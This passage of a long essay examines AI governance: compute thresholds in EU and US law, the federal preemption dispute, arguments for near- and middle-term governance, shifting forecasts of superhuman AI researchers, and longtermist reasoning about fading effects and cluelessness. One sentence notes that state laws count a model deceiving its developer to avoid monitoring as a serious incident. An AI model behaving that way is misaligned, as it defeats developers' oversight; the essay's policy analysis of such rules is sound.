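Copying is the better explanation, since the similarities go far beyond the number. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the federal draft closely follows the state laws in how it defines a frontier model and a large developer, and in its duties to publish a safety framework, report on new models and disclose serious incidents. Copying is also practical, because once companies have worked out which of their models count under California's law, a different number elsewhere creates extra work. Each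 state that adopts 10^26 makes it slightly more convenient for the next state to do the same, much as each new QWERTY typist made the keyboard more useful to employers.

It is harder to tell whether a different starting threshold would have led to a different outcome. The closest comparison is Europe, which started with a threshold of 10^25 and kept it. If there were one obviously correct number, European and American lawmakers should both have moved towards it.

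But the European threshold is a presumption, so officials can correct some of its mistakes case by case, while the American one is part of a definition. A low threshold with exceptions could be as reasonable as a high one without them. European lawmakers may also have a lasting preference for stricter rules, which would keep their threshold lower whatever number they had started with. As with the urn and the coin, we can't tell from the difference alone whether it comes from an early choice or a constant preference.

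It is also unclear whether keeping either number does much harm. There are other ways to choose which models to regulate. *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the Commission's research arm published studies that proposed several thresholds for models with systemic risk and explained how to count computation. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether any of these alternatives is enough of an improvement to justify switching.

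As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will be able to train a model with 10^26 operations. The US federal draft would keep that threshold but exempt companies with revenue of $50 million or less, which none of the state laws does. It would also have the government's AI testing center recommend each year, from 2028, whether to update the definitions. If the center recommended a new threshold and Congress ignored it, that would be much stronger evidence that early choices persist than any we have so far.

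### The limits of a short record

The executive order dates from 2023, and the AI Act came into force in August 2024. Even five full years of experience wouldn't be enough to tell whether a law was becoming entrenched or had survived by luck. Suppose two countries each have a law with a 5 per cent chance of repeal in each of its first five years. The annual risk then stays at 5 per cent in the first country but falls to 0.5 per cent in the second, because companies and officials there have come to depend on the law. Each law has a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years, but the chance of lasting fifty is 8 per cent in the first country and 62 per cent in the second.

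The AI Act has not faced much of a change of government either. Voters elected a new Parliament in 2024, but the Commission designed both the Act and its revision, the Omnibus, and Ursula von der Leyen was its president when it proposed each. In the United States the presidency did change hands, and the new president ended the federal reporting duty on his first day. That duty rested on an executive order, which is unusually easy to revoke, so its end is little evidence of how a statute would have fared.

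The most expensive parts of the European law are also untested. Companies haven't yet paid the full cost of meeting the high-risk duties, and nobody has been fined for breaking them. A duty can survive a revision partly because it hasn't yet provoked enough opposition. If the EU postpones the duties again instead of letting them take effect in December 2027, the four levels of risk will have survived on paper, but their most demanding part still won't be in force.

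### The dispute over preemption

The next revision in the United States could be much larger, because Congress may override the state laws. In 2025 some federal lawmakers tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the measure from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Department of Commerce to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. That is harder while Congress has passed no general AI law.

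The Obernolte-Trahan draft is narrower than the ten-year ban. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI, and laws that apply to everyone would remain in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document said the draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

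The sponsors want uniform rules for the whole country. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an article in which they also argue that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". Their draft is stricter than the state laws in some respects. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside auditor every six months. Virginia's legislature had considered that idea but decided only to study it.

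Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". States can now go beyond what federal law requires, and he objects that the draft would turn the federal minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risks, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In some places the draft would protect less than state laws do. Developers would have 15 days to report most serious incidents, as in California, whereas the New York and Illinois laws allow 72 hours. The draft's definition of such an incident also leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which the state laws include.

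The line between development and use could also cause trouble. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a state law governing how companies offer chatbots to the public. Such a law would probably survive, but a court might decide that it regulated development if complying with it meant training the model differently.

A three-year clause could be a mistake lasting a generation only if its effects outlived it. That could happen if Congress kept renewing it, and companies used to a single set of rules would have a reason to ask for renewal. States might also lose the staff and experience they need to write good rules later. But if the clause expired on time, states could return to the subject knowing more about AI than they do now. Three years is a long time in AI, even though it is short for most laws. Three years before the draft appeared, neither Europe nor America had agreed on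 a compute threshold.

Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced their draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Trahan is a Democrat, but a House Democratic commission on AI criticised the draft as inadequate for the scale of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

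Any new law will also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. He wants to get rid of state AI laws, so he has little reason to sign a federal standard that leaves them all in place. Democrats may therefore have to accept some preemption to get a national law before 2029, or rely on the states until then.

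## The case for near- and middle-term governance

The fight over preemption concerns rules that may last three years. Some researchers think that getting such rules right is also the best way to influence the distant future. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions that people create early tend to last, so today's will shape how people handle much more powerful AI.
2. People understand the next few years better than later decades, so they are more likely to choose well about them.
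3. Good institutions, and people who know how to run them, are useful in many different futures.
4. The best way to influence the far future is therefore to govern the next stage of AI well.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues for the first premise, as does Stix in arguing for care over the first AI agencies. The second comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, although they value near-term work for its own sake. The third comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who helped found AI governance as a field. He also strengthens the second premise by arguing that detailed plans for the distant future fail.

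The premises alone don't justify the word "best" in the conclusion. For example, a new agency might have a 40 per cent chance of still mattering when far more powerful AI arrives. If its designers have a 60 per cent chance of getting it right, and a bad design would do as much harm as a good one would do good, the agency's expected benefit is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 8 per cent of what a good, lasting agency would achieve. A plan written today for that later stage might be certain to do as much good as a good, lasting agency if it were used, but have only a 5 per cent chance of being used. Its expected benefit would then be 5 per cent, so the agency would be the better choice. But if the agency's designers had only a 55 per cent chance of getting it right, its expected benefit would fall to 4 per cent, and the plan would be better.

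### Why Dafoe prefers people to blueprints

In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe considers how to prepare for a dangerous military race in AI, in which governments might need some form of international control. He predicts that any plan written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", because too much depends on which governments are strong, what the technology can do and where anyone could control it. He still thinks people should try to write such plans, because they learn a great deal by doing so.

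His "asset-decision model" of research has two stages. Researchers first build up assets, including technical solutions, strategic ideas, competent advisers, credibility, contacts and a shared view of the risks. Those assets later help someone, such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state, to make an important decision well. For example, a student might write a thesis on verifying arms treaties that hardly anyone reads, but ten years later be working nearby when a minister needs advice on verification.

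Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. For technical research on AI safety, he puts the share lower, though still above half. Most of the value of vaccine research, by contrast, comes from the vaccine itself. He nevertheless advises most AI governance researchers to concentrate on writing good papers. Governments likewise fund basic science mainly on its scientific merits, and get trained scientists and new companies as by-products.

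Dafoe's main example is the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his work helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see early that the world would need some global control over them. But what happened after the war depended on details nobody could have planned for: bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the rules of the new United Nations and the personalities of a few men. The most serious American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, nearly stopped the proposal. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, then distorted it and argued for it badly.

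This history supports Dafoe's claim about blueprints better than his claim about people. The United States had brilliant experts, some with access to its leaders, and the attempt still failed. Experts had more success later. According to *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), technical and social scientists formed a community opposed to missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. They agreed on concrete goals, kept in contact with Soviet scientists and persuaded important American officials, which prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty came 26 years after the Baruch plan failed.

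The 80 per cent figure is Dafoe's rough personal estimate, but he says the written product matters more once a problem becomes urgent and somebody needs a text, such as the constitution of an important new institution. Legislators in Brussels, Washington and several American states are now drafting texts on AI, so by Dafoe's reasoning the written product's share has probably risen since 2020.

The field Dafoe wanted has grown. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years earlier. Ord says hundreds of people now work on it and many governments seek their help. It is much harder to show that those governments have made better decisions as a result.

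### Baum's medium-term hypothesis

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Baum aims to reconcile "presentists", who think current AI deserves most of the attention, with "futurists", who favour work on AI that matches or exceeds people. The paper's near term covers AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built. The long term begins with human-level general intelligence, and the medium term is the time between. Baum's "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that some part of the medium term matters by both groups' standards.

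The hypothesis could easily be false. The medium term might be a "dead zone" that presentists find too speculative and futurists find too insignificant. The hypothesis is more likely to hold if today's techniques, or today's disputes about AI, last until human-level AI arrives. Baum looked for this kind of continuity in four areas.

Governance institutions gave the case its strongest support because they can last for decades. The United Nations Security Council has had the same five permanent seats since 1945, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has operated since 1988. Baum thought a similar panel on AI that Canada and France had proposed might also last.

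The result for collective action, meaning cooperation between AI developers who each have a reason to cut corners, was ambiguous. Governments are unlikely to give up enough sovereignty for strict global rules. Private owners can manage a forest by charging for access, but access to software is hard to restrict. Chipmakers could in principle require their customers to behave safely, but most of the benefit would go to others. Voluntary cooperation among developers was promising but had little track record.

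**Corporate development** depended on whether research towards human-level AI would also make money in the short term, which Baum left open. If it did, companies would have a strong reason to resist regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had. Such research now seems to be making money. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes a boom in coding agents, which AI companies both sell and use to build their next models.

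Militaries gave this case some support. They plan over decades (the US Air Force expects to fly its 1960s B-52 bombers through the 2050s) and were already studying human-level AI. Baum thought they could encourage caution because they want reliable weapons, but mostly in peacetime. An American naval research official told an interviewer that the US had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Asked whether it would keep opposing autonomous weapons, he replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?", suggesting that the answer would depend on whether the country had been attacked.

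The Security Council supports the wider argument's first premise, that institutions last, but counts against the third, that they stay useful. Baum acknowledges that its permanent membership arguably no longer fits the world. The membership stays the same because adding Brazil or India might bring objections from Argentina or Pakistan. A body built for today's AI could also last but be wrong for later AI, as the AI Act's exemption for testing may already be.

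Baum answers that people can bring new concerns into an existing body. The published plans for the Canadian and French panel didn't mention human-level AI, but its members could still have taken it up. This works best where a mandate is loose, but a loose mandate also makes concerns easy to remove. The American testing institute, for example, lost its work on discrimination within two years of its founding.

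### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas worry that the two groups could waste a chance to influence policy by arguing with each other. AI policy was still flexible when they wrote, but they expected it to become rigid as politicians and companies settled on their own ways of describing the problem. Politicians might also see divided experts as competing lobbies. In 2003, for instance, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned an uncertain subject into a contest between two camps.

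They propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for when people adopt a shared policy and set aside their disagreement about why it is right. This suits cases where the disagreement won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached agreement this way.

For AI, Stix and Maas suggest four subjects: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on tools that manipulate or monitor citizens. A limit on AI surveillance, for example, could appeal both to someone worried about privacy today and to someone who fears that a future government will use such tools to make its values permanent.

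Some futurists object that much larger changes will outweigh anything people achieve on near-term issues. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this case against Narayanan and Kapoor. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that calculations about what AI can't do won't matter once the resulting systems exist. Stix and Maas, however, argue that near-term problems affect how vulnerable society is when dangerous systems arrive, and that surveillance, automation and military AI will become more disruptive as the technology improves.

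How much a near-term policy matters later depends on which institutions, skills and habits it leaves in place when AI starts to improve itself quickly. A government team that could inspect a company's unreleased models might make a great deal of difference at that point, but a rule about bias in hiring software would probably make little.

Two groups with opposed forecasts have since tried something close to what Stix and Maas proposed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. That November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* set out what Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the scenario's authors agreed on. All five wanted independent audits, public reports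 on safety measures, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and no AI control over critical systems.

Agreement among experts didn't lead to quick action. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on audits and transparency, though a bill in Congress has since included both measures.

The agreement could also break if circumstances changed, as Stix and Maas had warned of such bargains. In November 2025 both sides thought that AI able to do virtually everything people do would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had moved its forecasts much closer and was calling for a pause in development. Both sides could still support audits, but the audits no longer addressed what one side considered the main emergency.

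Stix and Maas also warn that a quick agreement on one policy can end a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. They add that when people agree only on a phrase such as "responsible development", this hides their dispute without producing a policy.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as their main answer to catastrophic risks. They want governments to prepare for harm in general and put less effort into stopping particular technologies that might cause it. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

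Narayanan and Kapoor take computer security as their model. When viruses began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. For AI, they propose helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A hospital with good defences is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent, so this is a clear case of the third premise.

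The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) contrasts resilience with "nonproliferation", which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. It argues that nonproliferation worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A restriction therefore delays access by a few months, unless governments keep tightening it. The essay sets a higher bar for policies that act on predicted harms, burden people who didn't cause those harms, or bypass normal lawmaking, and a still higher one for policies that do all three.

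Their emphasis has changed since 2025. Narayanan now says that the framework applies "unless and until" there is a break such as AI improving itself (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research group that will look for early signs of such a break. They accept that advanced AI is transformative, but expect slow adaptation by people and organisations to limit the pace of change. They say existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central".

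The journalist Derek Thompson has raised the hardest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. AI systems develop abilities that even their makers didn't expect, so nobody may know in time what to defend. They can't answer this with their argument about slow adoption, and they agree that an attacker needn't wait for organisations to change. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. It could be far worse if attackers had a similar period of advantage with biological weapons.

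They also concede that resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together, which the American government does badly. Restrictions on a few companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone. Resilience therefore depends on ordinary government improving fast enough.

### When policies that look robust conflict

The third premise is easiest to believe about policies that help however AI develops, but many important policies help only in some cases. If AI develops gradually, making powerful models widely available lets hospitals and small companies use them for defence. If AI can soon improve itself, the same policy could give dangerous systems to anyone who wants them. Restricting access might prevent a catastrophe in the second case, but would weaken defenders and concentrate power in the first.

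The table gives invented values for three policies in each case.

| Policy | AI develops gradually | AI rapidly improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| Keep powerful models widely available | +10 | −30 |
| Restrict who can build and release them | −10 | +20 |
| Require audits and public reports | +3 | +3 |

If a legislature has time for only one of these measures, wide availability is best when the chance of rapid self-improvement is below about 18 per cent, audits are best between about 18 and 43 per cent, and restriction is best above that. People with opposite forecasts can therefore agree that audits are worthwhile, even though neither group would choose them first.

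A legislature can combine audits with either of the other policies, but even audits may not be neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that emergency powers over AI companies would keep growing, and an office that inspects every large model could later start licensing them. Someone who wants a pause might support audits for that reason.

### If the shortest forecasts are right

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. This is an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

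The middle term, when recognisable institutions still handle more capable AI, might then last only a year or two. Baum's hypothesis would be more likely to hold, because the near and long terms would be so close together that both groups would have to care about the same events. But such a short middle term would leave little time to build anything. The EU's amendments to the AI Act took eight months from proposal to publication, and someone who starts a doctorate in AI governance this winter would finish too late.

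Governments would mostly have to use what they already have: the Commission's new powers, a few state laws and two testing institutes, one of them very small. The assets Dafoe describes, such as an adviser whom a president trusts, would still be valuable if they already existed. He wrote in 2020 that the more people expect rapid AI self-improvement soon, the more they should concentrate on the groups most likely to build it. So on the shortest forecasts, his reasoning favours work inside and around a handful of companies over building a broad field.

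The middle term could still be longer, for two reasons. First, the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeeded, governments would need ways to verify the agreement and people to run it, which would be an especially demanding form of middle-term governance. Second, a breakthrough inside a company needn't transform hospitals, courts and ministries at once. Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, so recognisable institutions might still be handling AI for some time after a superhuman researcher existed.

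### Reasons not to rely on one forecast

The largest influence on the November forecast was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI itself now causes about 80 per cent of the extra speed. Since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is the figure in the forecast.

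METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. With the same 80 per cent guess, AI's contribution would then range from almost no speed-up to making progress 2.5 times as fast. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence.

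Most tests in the index have clear goals and checkable answers. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is much weaker at open-ended research, and say expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first trials. If open-ended work limits the pace of research, faster progress on the index is weak evidence of when a superhuman researcher will arrive. But companies are improving their agents quickly, so the trial result may not hold for long.

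The forecasters have also revised their forecasts often. When *AI 2027* appeared, three of its authors gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that could do virtually everything people do. By November 2025 those dates had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In February 2026 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure the pair later raised to about 75 per cent. In April Kokotajlo moved his date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported that its forecasts "haven't changed much" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

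The jump to 2027 came less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's report at less than 4 per cent, and they haven't settled on why the model was wrong.

Forecasters should respond to new evidence, so frequent revision doesn't make the latest forecast wrong, but a legislature could begin work under one forecast and finish under a very different one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would allow, or if it has no fallback for a later date.

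Ord recommends planning for a wide range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI. In March his median was 2038, with an 80 per cent chance of arrival between 3 and 100 years from then. He gave a 1 in 5 chance that it would come within five years. A project that takes five years to produce results, and is worthless if transformative AI comes first, therefore keeps 80 per cent of its value. If someone instead puts that chance at 65 per cent, the project keeps only 35 per cent of its value, so it would have to be almost three times as good as one that produces results immediately. Training a new generation of officials might still be worthwhile, but far fewer projects would be.

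## Whether effects on the distant future fade or can be foreseen

Training a new generation of officials might help governments handle transformative AI. For the training to also improve the world in the year 3000, its effects would have to last that long and be good. Some people expect wash-out, meaning that an action's effects fade until the long-run future is, in expectation, the same as it would have been without the action. Others accept that effects may last but think nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

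If a project's effects would fade, a planner should look for more durable projects. But if nobody can tell whether a project is good, making it durable could prolong a mistake.

### How fast an effect fades

Suppose a new AI treaty changes the world, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that an outside event cancels that change. On average, about 37 per cent of the effect remains after 100 years and less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000. If the yearly chance is 0.01 per cent instead, about 90 per cent remains after 1,000 years. Over an unlimited future, the average total effect is the equivalent of 100 years at full strength with a 1 per cent yearly chance of cancellation, and 10,000 years with a 0.01 per cent chance.

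The difference the treaty makes could disappear if governments abandon it, or if they would have agreed a similar one later had the first talks failed. A constant rate is a simplification, since the effects of the state referendums faded early and then levelled off.

### Tarsney's model

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very long-run future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests whether the view fails if the effects of actions fade over time. He imagines a charity with $1 million to spend. It could fund public health work in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives at roughly $3,000 each, or research to prevent pandemics that could wipe out humanity.

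The health programme yields about 10,000 years of healthy life, which Tarsney uses as the unit of value. In the model, the research is useful only if it changes whether a civilisation exists 1,000 years from now, and time is measured from that date.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | How much the research raises the probability that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years | 2 × 10^-14 |
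| vₑ | Yearly value, on Earth, of having a civilisation rather than none | 600,000 units |
| r | Expected number of events per year that cancel the difference | Left open |
| t | Years since the clock started | Runs from 0 to T |
| T | When the calculation stops | 500 million years if people stay on Earth, 10^14 if they settle space |
| vₛ | Yearly value of each star that people settle | 30,000 units |
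| s | Speed at which settlement spreads | One-tenth of the speed of light |
| n(x) | Number of stars within distance x of Earth | Astronomers' estimates |

Tarsney bases the value of p on a deliberately pessimistic guess that if all of humanity worked only on survival for 1,000 years, it could raise its chances of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, which gives a 1 in 50 trillion chance of making the difference.

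Two kinds of event count towards r. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research saved, or a new intelligent species could replace one that died out. After either event, it would no longer matter whether the research succeeded.

If people stay on Earth, the expected value of the research is:

p × vₑ × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to T

Here e^(−rt) is the probability that nothing has cancelled the difference by year t, and the integral adds this up over all the years. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r. Multiplying p by vₑ gives 0.000000012, so the expected value is about 0.000000012/r. The health programme is worth 1, so the research is better only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year, which means fewer than one cancelling event every 83 million years on average.

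If people settle other stars from the start of the period, the formula becomes:

p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(st)] × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to T

The break-even rate is now about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. This threshold is much easier to meet because the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so an effect that survives longer also reaches far more people. Cutting the annual rate, r, from 0.0001 to 0.00001 makes the research 10,000 times as valuable.

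Both rates depend heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the Solar System came to support 100 times as much value as Earth does today, the break-even rate without space settlement would be 0.006 a year, or about one cancelling event every 170 years.

Tarsney expects the effects of institutional reforms to fade faster than those of work against extinction, because people can undo a reform, or adopt it later if the first attempt fails. If an AI law's effects fade at 1 per cent a year and people stay on Earth, p times vₑ would have to be about 830,000 times as large as in Tarsney's example for the law to match the health programme per dollar. A parliament might conceivably manage that, since its decisions can change far more than one research grant can. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also think the case for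 longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

### Why an uncertain rate favours slow fading

Nobody knows the true value of r. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the treaty's effects fade at 1 per cent a year and a 10 per cent chance that they fade at 0.01 per cent. The expected total is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,090 full years of the effect. The unlikely slower rate accounts for 92 per cent of this. Averaging the two rates first would give about 0.9 per cent a year and a total of only 111 years, because it gives too little weight to the small chance of a very long-lasting effect.

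Tarsney uses the same reasoning to defend the pandemic research. If we guess that space settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and that r would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a millionth or less, the research is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme, even with the pessimistic value of p.

Many people see this as a defect in the reasoning. The charity would give up saving about 333 lives for a 1 in 50 trillion chance of making any difference, and most of the value of that chance would depend on further unlikely assumptions. Tarsney says the combined probability could be 10^-18 or less. Philosophers call a willingness to always act on such calculations "fanaticism".

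Some of Tarsney's larger totals also assume that future people might settle space at 80 per cent of the speed of light and use most of the energy of each star. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of such things might be as low as 10^-1000, which Tarsney considers overconfident. Nobody can check such small probabilities by experiment, yet the totals vary enormously with them.

But philosophers haven't agreed on a better rule. A charity that ignores every probability below one in a billion, for example, may ignore a thousand separate dangers that together are worth preventing. Tarsney also points out that the problem is much smaller with less pessimistic estimates. If $1 million could reduce the risk by 1 in 10 million, and the assumptions about space were each more likely than not, the case for the research would no longer depend on such tiny probabilities.

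### Simple and complex cluelessness

Even if a treaty were certain to last 10,000 years, people might be unable to tell whether it would do more harm than good. Hilary Greaves distinguishes two reasons for this in *Cluelessness* (2016).

Suppose a parliament is voting on whether companies need a licence to train the largest AI models. The result changes what time some members get home, and a few of them conceive different children than they otherwise would have. One of those children might have a descendant who becomes a dictator. But the opposite result could lead to a dictator just as easily, through the same kind of accident, a situation Greaves calls simple cluelessness.

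These accidental effects won't actually cancel out, and the difference between the two possible worlds will probably grow as they accumulate over the centuries. But the *expected* difference is zero, because each story about a yes vote has an equally plausible counterpart about a no vote, so members of parliament can ignore these effects.

The effects of licensing itself are harder to dismiss. Licences might prevent a catastrophe and give officials experience they will need with later systems. They might also leave a few companies in control of AI for generations, or push development into countries with weaker rules. These arguments concern different things and do not cancel out, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves calls this problem complex cluelessness. Her main example is charity. Saving children from malaria also affects population size, and people disagree about whether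 that effect is good. Large government decisions, such as whether to go to war, raise the same problem.

Complex cluelessness differs from thinking that the odds are exactly even. If a member of parliament gave licensing a 50 per cent chance of doing good and a 50 per cent chance of doing equal harm, any small extra benefit, such as a library paid for by licence fees, should decide the vote. But most people who are torn over licensing would still be torn after hearing about the library.

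Greaves's treatment of the simple cases assumes that people should give possibilities equal probability when they have no reason to favour one. This principle can lead to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour might give "red" a probability of one-half, because the book is either red or not, or one-tenth, because red is one of ten listed colours. Greaves answers that a restricted version of the principle is enough for cases with exact counterparts. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disagrees, arguing that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make even the accidental effects a problem.

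### What to do about complex cluelessness

One response is to choose a probability anyway. Suppose licensing will produce either a long-run benefit of 100 or a long-run harm of 100. A member of parliament who thinks the benefit is 55 per cent likely gets an expected value of +10 and votes yes. A colleague with the same evidence might settle on 45 per cent and vote no. Standard Bayesian theory can allow both to be rational, in which case it doesn't help parliament decide which of them is right.

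Another response is to accept a range of probabilities. If the evidence supports anything from 40 to 60 per cent, the expected value of licensing runs from −20 to +20. Greaves considers several rules for such cases, including a permissive one that allows either vote because neither is better across the whole range, and a strict one that forbids both because each is worse somewhere in it. Under the rule Greaves finds most promising, there is no definite answer about whether either vote is permissible, which might explain why these decisions feel uncomfortable.

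Near-term benefits can settle the vote if they are large enough. Adding a certain benefit of 5 makes the range −15 to +25, so the member is still undecided. Adding 30 makes it +10 to +50, so the member should vote yes.

People can also try to learn more before deciding. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) suggest funding research into better ways to influence the future. This could narrow the range, but only if the research finds something reliable and people use it well, both of which are also uncertain.

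Greaves also wonders whether the problem is as deep as it feels. People choose careers and decide whether to have children without any agreed way to weigh the arguments, and most aren't paralysed. But a career choice is easier to correct than a law meant to last for centuries, because someone who dislikes a job can usually find that out within a year or two and leave.

### Thorstad's argument about scope

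The case for planning far ahead requires only that some actions have large, predictable effects on the distant future. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such actions are scarce. He thinks the best available option rarely has expected long-run benefits that exceed the short-run effects of every alternative.

Large lasting effects seem to be unusual. Thorstad cites studies of American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, which found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Big effects can still dominate the expected value if their probability falls slowly as their size grows, but they contribute almost nothing if it falls quickly. For example, if the number of lives saved follows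 a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten, the chance of saving more than fifty is below one in a million.

Possible benefits and harms may also offset each other. Thorstad calls this "washing out", which is different from the fading that Tarsney models. When evidence about the distant future is weak, Thorstad thinks people should stay close to their starting assumption that good and bad effects are equally likely. The evidence on forecasting is thin. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to mark right or wrong.

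Finally, people can choose only from the options they know about. For example, treating a particular group of seventeen children for blindness, each on a particular day, might set off events that greatly improve the long-run future, but a donor has no way of finding those children.

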